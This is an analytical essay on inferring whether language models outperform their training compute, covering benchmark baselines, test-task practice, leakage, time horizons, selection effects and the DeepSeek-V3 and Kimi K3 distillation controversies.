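Developers also choose what their models should be good at. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* looked for signs of this with principal component analysis, which Ruan and colleagues also used. The method finds the weighted sums of benchmark scores that best separate models, each uncorrelated with the ones before it.

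One weighted sum of the task scores accounted for about half of the variation. Its main weights were all positive and fairly similar, so it amounts to general capability. The next sum gave positive weight to operating a computer and doing office work, and negative weight to understanding video and to the hardest tier of FrontierMath. The five models that scored highest on it were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, and the five lowest were all from OpenAI. This second sum was only borderline significant compared with random data, and Epoch AI had filled in missing scores from those of similar models, but it matches Anthropic's known focus on coding and computer use.

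The post describes two possible explanations for the large general component. One is that a single ability underlies all the tasks, so improving it raises performance on all of them. The other is that the abilities are separate and developers improve each of them because customers want them all. Benchmark scores would look much the same either way, but a residual would mean different things. If there is one underlying ability, a model that beats the curve on one test should beat it on others, whereas if there are many, the residual mainly reflects where the developer spent its effort. Epoch AI takes the Claude pattern as slight evidence for the second view.

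Benchmarks mostly rank models in a similar order. In another analysis, Epoch AI calculated rank correlations between pairs of benchmarks, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. The median was 0.73 overall, 0.79 for pairs in the same category, such as two mathematics tests, and 0.68 for pairs in different categories. But some of this agreement comes only from the wide range of release dates, which Epoch AI warns raises the correlations. Almost any test, for example, will rank a 2025 model above GPT-2.

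What matters for a baseline is whether two benchmarks agree about which models beat expectations, after the effect of compute is taken out. Suppose each benchmark has a correlation of 0.8 with compute (an invented figure) and 0.73 with the other. The correlation that remains at equal compute is

(0.73 − 0.8 × 0.8) / (1 − 0.8²) = 0.25

So two tests that agree well about which model is better could agree very little about which is more efficient.

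### Tests that are too easy or too hard

Each benchmark is also useful for comparing models only within a limited range of capability. In Epoch AI's plots of scores against its capability index, benchmarks with steep S-curves saturate quickly, while those with shallower curves stay informative over a wider range of models.

Chance has a much larger effect on the compute factor near the ends of the curve. The table gives the compute factor that corresponds to one standard error on a 200-question test, using the MMLU-Pro slope of 0.789. One standard error is a typical amount for a score to vary because of which questions the test includes.

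| True score | Standard error in points | Standard error in log-odds | Compute factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3.5 | 0.14 | 1.5 |
| 90% | 2.1 | 0.24 | 2.0 |
| 97% | 1.2 | 0.41 | 3.4 |
| 99% | 0.7 | 0.71 | 8.0 |

At 99% accuracy, getting two questions right or wrong by luck can look like a large difference in efficiency. Mistakes in the answer key make this worse. If 3% of the listed answers are wrong, a model that answers every question correctly will score about 97%, and more compute can't raise that to 99% unless the model reproduces some of the key's mistakes.

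### Practice for the kind of test

Newer models usually score higher than older ones trained with the same compute. Some of that lead may come from being trained for the kind of task in the benchmark, according to Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*. This training need not include the actual test questions. A developer might add question-and-answer examples to its pre-training text, as Qwen's developers did, or choose its text by checking which mix gives better benchmark results, as Meta did for Llama 3. The paper describes this as legitimate, or at least unavoidable, but notes that developers do it to very different extents.

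The study covers 56 base models with 70 million to 70 billion parameters. It splits them at November 2023, around the time developers began to describe these practices in their reports, and fits

A = α × max(0, log C − c) + θ × N + r

where A is accuracy, C is pre-training compute and r is the score from guessing. Scores stay at r until the logarithm of compute reaches c and then rise with slope α. N is 1 for a newer model and 0 for an older one, so θ is the newer models' lead at equal compute. On MMLU the lead was 7.3 points, and on GSM8K it was 19.1.

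Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues then trained every model on the same practice material, going through it three times. For MMLU, they used about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks' training sets, and for GSM8K, about 600,000 mathematics problems with solutions. Older models improved a great deal and newer ones only a little. The newer models' lead shrank to about half a point on each benchmark, too small to distinguish from zero. They later repeated the comparison on five harder benchmarks without choosing new practice material for them.

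| Benchmark | Newer models' lead | Difference after equal practice |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 19.1 points | 0.5 |
| MMLU | 7.3 | 0.5 |
| MMLU-Pro | 3.6 | 2.4 |
| BBH | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| MATH Level 5 | 1.6 | 1.3 |
| MuSR | 1.5 | 0.0 |
| GPQA | 1.4 | 0.2 |

The remaining lead is statistically significant only on MMLU-Pro and MATH Level 5, perhaps partly because the practice was poorly matched to these tests. Most practice questions had four options, for example, while MMLU-Pro questions usually have ten. When the team cut MMLU-Pro questions to four options, practice reduced the lead from 4.9 points to 1.6, which was no longer significant.

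For a 7-billion-parameter model trained on 2 trillion tokens, three passes through the mathematics problems add only about 0.03% to the FLOP count. Yet when the team trained older models on the problems for a single pass, the models' GSM8K scores rose by 22 points on average. A baseline that predicts scores from compute alone cannot account for this gain.

The team also changed the format of the questions. ARC and HellaSwag normally take the continuation to which the model assigns the highest probability as its answer, without showing it lettered options. In that format, newer models had no significant lead. When the team rewrote the same questions as lettered multiple choice, newer models led by 12.0 points on ARC and 11.4 on HellaSwag. When the team removed the lettered options from MMLU, the lead there almost vanished. Newer models had apparently become better at answering multiple-choice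 questions without knowing many more of the answers.

GSM8K is harder to interpret because working through 600,000 solved problems may teach a model some mathematics as well as prepare it for the test, as it presumably would a person. In that case, the newer models' lead was a real improvement in ability that came from well-chosen text instead of extra compute. The improvement can be real even though equal practice shows that older models could have made it too.

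Practice can also affect which developers look efficient. When the team divided the models by language instead of date, those trained on both English and Chinese text beat those trained mainly on English by 9 points on MMLU and 12 or 13 on GSM8K at equal compute. After equal practice, the difference was about one point on each. This division overlaps with the one by date, but some of the bilingual families, such as Baichuan, date from before November 2023. Similarly, Alibaba's Qwen 1.5 was clearly ahead of Llama 2 and of Pythia, an open research family, before practice, but all three followed nearly the same curve after equal practice.

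Training on practice questions changes the shape of the curve as well as its height. The older models' MMLU scores began to rise above guessing at about 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP before this training, and at 5.6 × 10^20 FLOP after 64,000 practice questions. The late rise before practice remained when MMLU was measured with a smoother score instead of marking each answer right or wrong, so right-or-wrong marking cannot have been the whole cause.

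All 56 models were trained with less than 10^24 FLOP, and the newest dates from June 2024, before reasoning models. Much the same pattern appeared in 36 chat and instruction-tuned models, but these results don't establish that equal practice would remove the differences between the leading models of 2026.

### Leaked questions

Test questions can also leak into the training data, and a model that has seen them may remember the answers. If a model remembers the answers to a leaked fifth of a test and can answer half of the other questions, it will score 20% + 0.8 × 50% = 60% instead of 50%. At the MMLU-Pro slope, that is the same gain as training with 3.3 times the compute.

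New questions solve this problem, but they do not remove the effect of practice. A model that has seen thousands of lettered multiple-choice questions will keep its advantage on a new set in the same format.

GPQA and MuSR help to separate the effect of practice from that of leakage. Hugging Face chose them for its second leaderboard partly because leakage seemed unlikely, since GPQA's owners restrict access to the questions and MuSR was new. Newer models still scored higher on both than older models trained with the same compute, but the lead disappeared when all the models were given the same practice. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues conclude that practice, not leakage, was probably responsible. Zhang and colleagues compared scores on MATH-500 and AIME 2025 and found no clear sign of leakage, which is consistent with this conclusion. Neither result rules out leakage in a particular model.

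### Long software tasks

Most benchmarks have a ceiling of 100%. METR's time horizon has no such ceiling because it measures the length of the tasks an AI system can complete. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) describes the method. METR has 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, and records how long each takes a professional, or uses an expert's estimate if the timings are missing or unreliable. A system's horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. GPT-4's horizon is about 4 minutes.

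Simple arithmetic explains why this number can grow without limit while a score levels off. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) considers a task made up of n independent steps, each of which fails with probability ε. The model completes the task half the time when

n = ln(0.5) / ln(1 − ε) ≈ 0.69 / ε

Raising accuracy per step from 99% to 99.5% doubles the time horizon, from 69 steps to 138, but a benchmark that tested single steps would show a gain of only half a percentage point. If the error per step falls as a power of compute, the horizon should rise as a power of compute.

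Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, checked this within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose members share a recipe. They found

time horizon ∝ (training compute)^0.454

so ten times the compute makes the horizon 2.8 times as long. A single slope explained 91% of the variation within the groups, and 95% when they adjusted compute for the split between parameters and tokens, as Owen did. The evidence is thinner than these percentages suggest. It rests on 30 data points from two families, and many of the horizons are estimates from other benchmarks. The team measured the Llama horizons directly, but with less care than METR usually takes. The curve also flattens somewhat at the top.

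Comparing models from different developers gives a steeper slope. The forum post *10x more training compute = 5x greater task length (kind of)* combined METR's horizons with Epoch AI's compute estimates and found that the horizon grew fivefold for each tenfold increase in compute. Part of that growth came from better methods, as the post points out. For the four OpenAI GPT models alone, the figure was 3.2. The slope strongly affects how efficient a model appears. A model whose horizon is twice as long as expected has a compute factor of 4.6 on Whitfill and colleagues' slope, but 2.7 on the forum post's.

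The same multiple of the time horizon can also mean different gains in ability, depending on the starting point. METR assumes that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time a task takes humans. Nguyen and Fithian instead let the data determine the curve, and predicted held-out results better. On their curve, tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are all about equally hard for AI systems, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. They say a jump from 4 minutes to 15 may be quite a small improvement, but on the slope from Whitfill and colleagues it would correspond to 18 times the compute.

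### What averaging can fix

Averaging many benchmarks cancels errors that are independent between tests, which is why Gadre and colleagues could predict an average over 17 benchmarks far more accurately than most of the individual scores. A combined scale such as the Epoch Capabilities Index also keeps one saturated test from dominating the result.

Averaging does not remove an effect that all the benchmarks share, however. If ten of them use lettered multiple choice, practice at multiple choice raises scores on all ten, and adding an eleventh of the same kind will not help. The average also depends on the mix of benchmarks, even among indices that look broad. Suppose a developer has concentrated on coding, and its model is 0.6 log-odds above the curve on coding benchmarks and 0.2 below it on everything else. In an index with eight coding tests out of twelve, the model's average residual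 is 0.33, a compute factor of 2.6. With four coding tests out of twelve, the residual is 0.07 and the factor is 1.2.

Statistical weighting does not fully solve this problem, because the weights still depend on which tests somebody chose to include. Epoch AI found that individual benchmarks' rank correlations with its index range from 0.46 to 0.96, so a model's index score can be a poor guide to its result on a particular test. In its post on the Claude pattern, Epoch AI also suspects that benchmarks attract attention when leading models do badly on them. Developers then work on those tasks, and their models may score higher on the next version of the index as a result.

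## When a model can be said to outperform its compute

Anyone who argues that a model does better than its compute allows is relying on four premises:

- Outsiders know how much compute the developer used.
- The baseline suits the model's release date and the task.
- The gap between the model's score and the baseline is larger than the ordinary scatter of models around it.
- Ordinary causes, such as methods the developer copied from published papers, are too small to explain the gap.

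The score can be perfectly genuine and the argument still fail, because each premise can be false on its own.

### Whether the compute is known

The developer is usually the only source for a model's training compute. Outsiders can count the model's parameters if the developer publishes them, but they cannot count the tokens it was trained on. Amodei makes this point about DeepSeek-V3 in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*. For a given model size, compute is proportional to the number of tokens, so a developer that reported a fifth of its tokens would appear five times as efficient as it was.

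Outsiders can estimate how much compute DeepSeek would have had to hide to explain all of DeepSeek-V3's compute factor of about 17 relative to Llama 3.1 405B. Anyone can verify the model's 37 billion active parameters, so the hidden compute would have to come from extra training tokens, about 250 trillion in total instead of the reported 14.8 trillion. Training would also have taken 45 million chip-hours instead of 2.7 million. Amodei cites reports that DeepSeek had 50,000 Nvidia chips of that generation, which could have supplied those hours in 38 days. The chips would therefore have been available, but DeepSeek would have had to find 250 trillion tokens of text or repeat the same text many times. A fourfold misstatement would need only about 60 trillion tokens and is much harder to rule out.

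When the compute figure is an outsider's estimate, a compute factor of 2 or 3 could come entirely from error in the estimate. Even Epoch AI's best grade, "confident", allows an error of a factor of 3 in either direction.

### Whether the baseline fits

The average curve is too old to use for judging the reasoning models of 2026. Even a curve 18 months out of date can make an ordinary model look many times as efficient as expected. The choice of task matters as much as the curve's date. Qwen2 72B, for example, outperformed Llama 3 70B by far more in mathematics than in science.

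An imperfect curve can still support the claim that a model outperforms its compute, as long as the gap remains under every reasonable curve. If a model looks efficient assuming methods improve threefold a year but not assuming they improve sixteenfold, the disagreement is about the rate of progress. The model can also be compared directly with others released in the same few months, tested in the same way and given similar post-training. Most errors in the date and the task then cancel. But training compute is known for few recent models, so the comparison group may contain only three or four.

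### Whether the gap exceeds the scatter

Mertens and colleagues found a 41-fold difference in compute efficiency between models at the 90th and 10th percentiles, after allowing for release period and developer. If the residuals roughly follow a bell curve when we express them as powers of ten of compute, this spread gives their standard deviation. The 90th percentile of a bell curve lies 1.28 standard deviations above the middle and the 10th lies 1.28 below, so one standard deviation is

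log10(41) / (2 × 1.28) = 0.63

and 10^0.63 is about 4.3. An ordinary model can easily look four times as efficient as expected, or a quarter as efficient. About 95% of models lie within 1.96 standard deviations, a factor of 17 either way. On MATH Level 5, where the difference between the percentiles was 186-fold, one standard deviation is a factor of 7.7 and the 95% range is a factor of 54.

These ranges are for a model compared with its own developer's average. Against the typical large developer, the differences between companies count too. The ten developer terms in the regression have a standard deviation of 0.36 in log-odds, or 0.46 in powers of ten of compute. Combining the two gives

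√(0.63² + 0.46²) = 0.78

which is a factor of 6, with a 95% range of 34 either way.

Some of this scatter comes from errors in the compute estimates. If the typical estimate were as good as those Epoch AI grades "confident", removing those errors would narrow the first 95% range from 17 to about 12. The bar is therefore somewhat lower when a model and those it is compared with all have well-documented compute.

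More evidence lowers it further. The next table assumes that a model's residuals on two benchmarks have a correlation of 0.25, as in the earlier invented example, and that residuals are independent across models.

| Evidence | One standard deviation | 95% range either way |
|---|---|---|
| One model, one benchmark | 4.3× | 17× |
| One model, average of four benchmarks | 2.6× | 6.5× |
| Four models from one developer, one benchmark | 2.1× | 4.1× |
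| Four models from one developer, four benchmarks | 1.6× | 2.6× |

Results from several of a developer's models are better evidence than results from one model on several benchmarks, because anything unusual about one training run affects all of that model's scores. Averaging across the models still doesn't remove errors they share. If the developer always reports half the compute it used, every model will look more capable for its compute than it is.

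Comparing a model with smaller members of its own family gives the narrowest range of expected capability, since compute explains over 90% of the differences within a family. But this only tests whether the model performs differently from what its family's training recipe would predict. If the recipe is unusually good, every member benefits, so the comparison won't reveal the advantage.

### Picking the most surprising model

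The calculation so far assumes that someone chose the model before seeing its score. In practice, people choose a model because its score surprised them, and among many ordinary models at least one will have a surprising score. The table gives the chance of seeing each compute factor when no model has a real advantage and the standard deviation is 4.3×.

| Compute factor of at least | One model chosen in advance | Best of 20 models | Best of 50 models |
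|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 13% | 94% | over 99% |
| 10 | 6% | 68% | 94% |
| 17 | 2.5% | 40% | 72% |
| 50 | 0.3% | 7% | 16% |

A single model is fairly unlikely to outperform its compute by a factor of 10, but in a group of 50, at least one model almost certainly will. To keep the chance of a false alarm at 5%, the required factor is about 11 for a model chosen in advance, 58 for the best of 20 models, and 87 for the best of 50.

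Selection also affects comparisons between companies. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) lists it as one possible reason for the rapid progress of Chinese models, because the comparison follows the two fastest-improving Chinese laboratories, whose risky choices have succeeded.

The remedy is to wait for the developer's next model. Nobody picked that model for its score, so if the first result was luck, the next should fall back towards the developer's average. The probability that two successive models both reach a factor of 10 by chance is about 1 in 300.

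### Whether ordinary causes cover it

Amodei calls an improvement that saves compute a "compute multiplier". By his account, every leading company regularly finds small ones of about 1.2×, sometimes finds one of about 2×, and very occasionally finds one of about 10×. Because these gains multiply, four of 1.2× and two of 2× can make a developer about 8.3 times as efficient without a major discovery.

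Developers also copy each other's work. Epoch AI points out that a small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release. After OpenAI released o1, several laboratories built reasoning models within months, some with several times less compute. Epoch AI puts DeepSeek's R1 at 4 × 10^24 FLOP and, as a speculative guess, o1 at 4 × 10^25. Another example is the open model Olmo 3, which beat the best open models of its size with a sixth of the training tokens. Its developers used distillation among other techniques, so distillation accounts for at most a sixfold reduction in training tokens.

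These causes explain a residual only if they helped this developer more than the developers whose models were used to fit the curve. If every developer adopts a new form of attention, the baseline rises and no one stands out. Epoch AI applies the same test to competition between companies. It doubts that laboratories with less compute innovate faster, and notes that published methods flow in both directions. Of the three routes it considers, it expects only distillation to favour the laboratories with less compute.

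Nobody can prove that the list of ordinary causes is complete, but one can estimate how much the known causes could contribute. Epoch AI guesses, with low confidence, that training on a rival's output narrows a tenfold compute gap severalfold but doesn't close it. A compute factor of 5 on a broad set of benchmarks therefore needs no special explanation, but a well-measured factor of 100 would be hard to explain by the known causes alone.

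Whether to subtract a developer's own inventions as an "ordinary cause" of a model's performance depends on the claim. If the claim is only that the developer uses compute well, subtracting them makes no sense, because they are part of how it does so. They need subtracting only when someone argues that the performance must have a hidden cause.

### DeepSeek-V3 in January 2025

DeepSeek-V3 became famous for a training cost of $5.6 million, which is the number of chip-hours DeepSeek reported multiplied by an assumed rental price of $2 per chip-hour. Many people compared that figure with the billions that American companies were spending. Amodei, who runs Anthropic, replied in January 2025 that the model was "an expected point on an ongoing cost reduction curve".

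Amodei guessed that the cost of reaching a given capability had been falling about fourfold a year. Anthropic had trained Claude 3.5 Sonnet between 9 and 12 months before the essay appeared, so he expected the trend alone to have cut the cost of an equally good model by a factor of 3 to 4 by then. He judged V3 to be worse than Sonnet by about a factor of 2 on the scaling curve, which should make it cheaper still. Multiplying the two factors gives an expected cost 6 to 8 times lower than Sonnet's.

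The actual saving is uncertain because Amodei says only that Sonnet cost "a few $10M's". If it cost $30 million, that is 5.4 times as much as V3, which gives a factor between 0.7 and 0.9. The factor would be about a half at $20 million, and between 1.1 and 1.5 at $50 million. On these figures, V3 was close to the trend, and perhaps slightly below it.

The average curve gives a very different answer. For a typical one of the ten major developers, whose terms average 0.844, the expected log-odds on MMLU-Pro at V3's compute are

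−21.10 + 0.789 × 24.52 + 0.692 + 0.844 ≈ −0.22

or 45% after the correction for guessing. V3 scored 73% after the same correction, and the difference is worth about 36 times the compute.

| V3 compared with | Compute factor |
|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with Amodei's allowances and a cost of $30 million | 0.7 to 0.9 |
| Llama 3.1 405B alone | 17 |
| A typical major developer on the average curve | 36 |

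V3's factor of 36 is just outside the 95% range of 34 for a model compared with the typical large developer. That would be fairly strong evidence if someone had picked V3 in advance, but it drew attention because its results were so surprising. With that much scatter, the best of 50 ordinary models would typically show a factor of about 52. V3 also benefits from being a mixture-of-experts model, unlike most of the models used to fit the curve.

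V3 looks very efficient compared with models whose developers publish their compute, but unremarkable compared with one leading closed model. Both can be true if the closed laboratories had better unpublished methods. But the comparison with the closed model relies on Amodei's word. He gave no exact cost for Sonnet, his company competes with DeepSeek, and he wrote the essay to argue for stricter controls on selling chips to China. He also took DeepSeek's description of its training at face value and declined to take a position on distillation.

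Amodei called the model's engineering innovations genuine and impressive, and said the real novelty was that a Chinese company had been the first to show the expected fall in cost. He also distinguished the cost of one training run from the company's total spending. DeepSeek reportedly had 50,000 chips, which would be worth about $1 billion. He guessed that this was within a factor of 2 or 3 of what the major American laboratories had.

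### Comparing countries instead of models

In May 2026 the newsletter Exponential View applied the argument to China as a whole. Huxiu's *中国AI，或许正在重演丰田逆袭底特律的剧本* (2026), a slightly abridged Chinese translation of the essay by Azeem Azhar and Hannah Petrovic, says that Chinese laboratories get 4 to 7 times as much intelligence from each unit of compute as a simple scaling law predicts. They are 6 to 8 months behind the United States, rather than the two to three years that the law implies.

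Azhar and Petrovic start from each country's stock of AI chips. The United States had about three times as much usable AI compute as China in 2023, and almost eight times as much by early 2026. They guess that half of China's compute is used to serve customers, which leaves Chinese laboratories at the end of 2025 with about as much compute for training as American ones had in mid-2023. They cite DeepSeek's estimate that the actual lag is three to six months, and a US government estimate of eight months.

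The prediction of two to three years assumes that training efficiency stays roughly constant. A laboratory with 2023's compute and 2025's methods should do much better than a 2023 laboratory. In the data of Ho and colleagues, the best available capability rose by about 0.55 a year, of which larger compute budgets contributed about 0.25 and better methods the rest. So if Chinese laboratories had the same methods as American ones and were 30 months behind in compute, their models should have been behind by

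30 × 0.25 / 0.55 ≈ 14 months

The table repeats this for other lags and converts the unexplained part to a compute factor, using the average slope of 0.168 from the same data.

| Lag in compute | Expected lag in capability | Unexplained, if the actual lag is 6 to 8 months | Compute factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 months | 11 months | 3 to 5 months | 2 to 4 |
| 30 months | 14 months | 6 to 8 months | 5 to 8 |
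| 36 months | 16 months | 8 to 10 months | 10 to 17 |

Shared progress roughly halves the expected lag but doesn't remove the anomaly. The compute factor in the middle row is about as large as the one in the essay. The other rows show that this factor is sensitive to the estimated compute lag, ranging from about 3 to more than 10 when the lag shifts by six months in either direction.

That lag is the weakest part of the comparison, because it is based on the difference between national stocks of chips, and no model trains on a country's whole stock. If an American company put 5% of its chips into one training run and a Chinese company put in 15%, an eightfold difference in chips would become a 2.7-fold difference in the compute used to train the two models. The difference in training compute could also be larger than the difference in chips. Five laboratories dominate training in the United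 States, while Azhar and Petrovic describe many more companies dividing up the Chinese supply, so each Chinese company may have far fewer chips than the national figure suggests.

The assumption that customers use half the compute is also uncertain. The essay puts Chinese use of AI models at about 9,000 trillion tokens a month in February 2026, or 300 trillion a day. An editor's note in the translation gives the official March figure as only a little over 140 trillion a day. If customers used a quarter of the compute instead of half, Chinese laboratories would have had 1.5 times as much for training.

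According to the essay, scarcity forced Chinese laboratories to economise, and open publication spread each improvement. DeepSeek introduced its compressed form of attention in May 2024, and within about a year Moonshot, Zhipu and Ant Group were using it. This plausibly explains why Chinese developers improve together. But American laboratories can read the same papers, so published methods alone should not give China a lasting advantage.

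### Kimi K3 in July 2026

When Moonshot released Kimi K3, American officials alleged that the company had made it by covertly distilling American models, including Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, on a large scale. Shen writes that Michael Kratsios, Donald Trump's science adviser, accused Moonshot of stealing American technology, and that Jacob Helberg, an under secretary of state, called it a "heist".

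Huang Zhenxin, the head of Moonshot's enterprise business, denied that K3 was a distilled copy of an existing model and told reporters that its improvement came from original changes to the architecture, according to 凤凰网's report on *Kimi K3*. Randy Xian, a Moonshot employee, wrote sarcastically that the company must have trained a new frontier model in 15 days. That was his count of the time between the public releases of Fable 5 and K3, but scaling01 counts 37 days.

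Moonshot claims that K3 scales 2.5 times as efficiently as K2, which came out a year earlier. That gain is modest by the standards of the field. It is less than half the sixfold yearly improvement that Ho and colleagues estimate for frontier models, and slightly more than the 2.1-fold rate from small pre-training experiments. The figure compares K3 only with Moonshot's earlier model, so even if it is exact, it can't show that Moonshot is more efficient than an American company.

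Nobody outside Moonshot can calculate K3's residual, because the company has not published the number of training tokens. Huang said that a new optimiser, the rule for adjusting the parameters during training, made training on 20 trillion tokens as effective as training on 40 trillion. If K3 trained on 20 trillion, which he did not say, its pre-training took about 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP. The training compute of the American models K3 competes with is also secret. scaling01 passes on estimates that Claude Opus 4.8 has around 1.5 trillion parameters and GPT-5.6 close to 3 trillion. If those are right, K3, with 2.8 trillion, is not a small model performing like a larger one.

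How K3 compares with other models depends on who chose the tests. Of the 35 benchmarks Moonshot published, K3 beat Opus 4.8 on 30, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Fable 5 on 12. scaling01 points out that 24 of the 35 test vision or agentic work and none is a demanding mathematics benchmark. In Epoch AI's preliminary results on FrontierMath, K3 scored below GPT-5.2 Pro, a seven-month-old model.

K3's measured lag behind the American frontier depends on the benchmark. It was 1.2 to 1.6 months on the Artificial Analysis index, which gives a lot of weight to coding and agentic tasks, and 4.4 to 5.3 months on a preliminary estimate of the Epoch Capabilities Index. At the rate of progress and the slope from Ho and colleagues, the difference between the two central estimates corresponds to a factor of about 2.8 in compute, more than Moonshot's entire claimed gain over K2. Both estimates compare K3 only with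 released models, and scaling01 suspects that American companies were holding back stronger ones.

K3 therefore fails the argument at its first premise. The model may be extraordinarily efficient or quite ordinary, and its published scores fit either.

### The advisory of September 2026

On 8 September 2026 the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI made the accusation formal in a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (AA26-251A, 2026). They allege that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI (Zhipu) have extracted billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. They describe distillation as the core of these companies' development strategy and say it substantially reduced the time and money needed to train a frontier model. According to the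 agencies, Moonshot used GPT-4o data to train K2 and a significant amount of Fable 5 data to train K3.

The agencies also call DeepSeek's $5.6 million figure misleading because it leaves out the true cost of the data the company allegedly took. Even if the allegation is correct, it does not change the FLOP count of V3's own training, only how much of the teachers' compute should be counted toward V3. Buying the tokens is cheap compared with training the model that writes them. At Azhar and Petrovic's prices, a million output tokens from Claude Opus 4.6 cost about $24, so 10 billion would cost about $240,000.

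Most of the models that the agencies say DeepSeek distilled for R1 and V3, including Claude 3.7 and GPT-5, came out after December 2024. Their output could have gone into later versions of V3, but not into the training run that the $5.6 million figure covers. GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which are also on the list, were available in time for that run.

China rejected the advisory the next day. *China slams US allegations on AI distillation* (2026), in the state-run China Daily, quotes foreign ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning urging the United States to stop "making unfounded accusations and smearing China". She attributed China's progress in AI to self-reliance and open cooperation. Stan (2026), in *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears*, notes that the ministry did not answer the allegations about particular companies, and that none of those companies was publicly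 known to have answered them.

### One number and several explanations

People have proposed at least four explanations for the high scores of Chinese models:

- **Undeclared chips.** The developer used more compute than it reported.
- **Distillation.** It trained on the output of stronger models. Kratsios had made this case in April 2026, when, as Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports, he warned that the practice delivers similar capabilities at a fraction of the cost.
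- **Stolen methods.** It obtained a competitor's secret techniques. Axios recalls a 2024 indictment of a former Google engineer for stealing AI trade secrets and sharing them with two Chinese companies.
- **Real efficiency.** It found better methods itself. Osmonbekov (2026), in *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US*, quotes Brendan Burke, an analyst at Futurum Group, who says Chinese laboratories found algorithms that make the attention calculation about ten times simpler.

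A residual cannot choose between them. Each one has the same effect on the plot, which is to put the model higher than its declared compute would. If each contributes its own multiple of compute, then

compute factor = undeclared compute × distillation × stolen methods × own improvements

The benchmark measures only the product of the causes' effects. A factor of 8 could come entirely from understated compute, from three causes that each contribute a factor of 2, or entirely from a new architecture. A larger residual makes it more likely that something needs explaining, but it doesn't favour any of the four causes.

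Evidence for one explanation over another has to come from somewhere else. Just Security, for example, concludes that China's apparent efficiency gains did not rest on engineering alone. It bases this on what American developers disclosed about use of their models, including Anthropic's count of more than 16 million exchanges with Claude by three Chinese laboratories. These disclosures are evidence of the laboratories' conduct, but the exchanges alone don't show how many points they added to any benchmark.

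### When the baseline contains copied models

If distillation is as widespread as the American agencies allege, it also raises the curve that people use to look for it. DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen are two of the ten major developers in Mertens and colleagues' data. Any gains their models made from foreign teacher models raise the average score at that level of compute, which makes the next distilled model look less unusual.

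Suppose distillation is worth a factor of 5 in compute and 30% of the models behind the curve have had it. The average then rises by 30% of the gain in log-odds, which is the same as multiplying everyone's compute by

5^0.3 ≈ 1.6

An otherwise ordinary distilled model now has a compute factor of 3.1 instead of 5. An ordinary undistilled model has a factor of 0.6, so it looks inefficient although nothing is wrong with it. If every model in the data had been distilled to the same extent, the effect of distillation would not appear in the residuals.

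Distilled models distort the upper boundary more, because they are concentrated at the top of the distribution. With the same invented numbers and a standard deviation of 4.3×, they raise the score that only 2% of models exceed by as much as a 2.5-fold increase in compute would.

Adding developer terms to the regression hides the effect of distillation even more. If a company uses distillation for every release, its average already includes the gain, so none of its models will stand out from the others. Similarly, if the whole industry adopts distillation over a year or two, the regression counts the gain as shared progress.

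Leaving the copied models out of the curve requires knowing which ones they are. One can fit the curve with and without models from the six companies that the agencies named, and see whether the conclusion about a new model changes. But this sorts the data based on an allegation, and it misses any unnamed developer that did the same. Using only models from before late 2024, when the alleged campaigns began, would avoid much of the problem, but a curve that old would make almost any model released in 2026 look remarkable.
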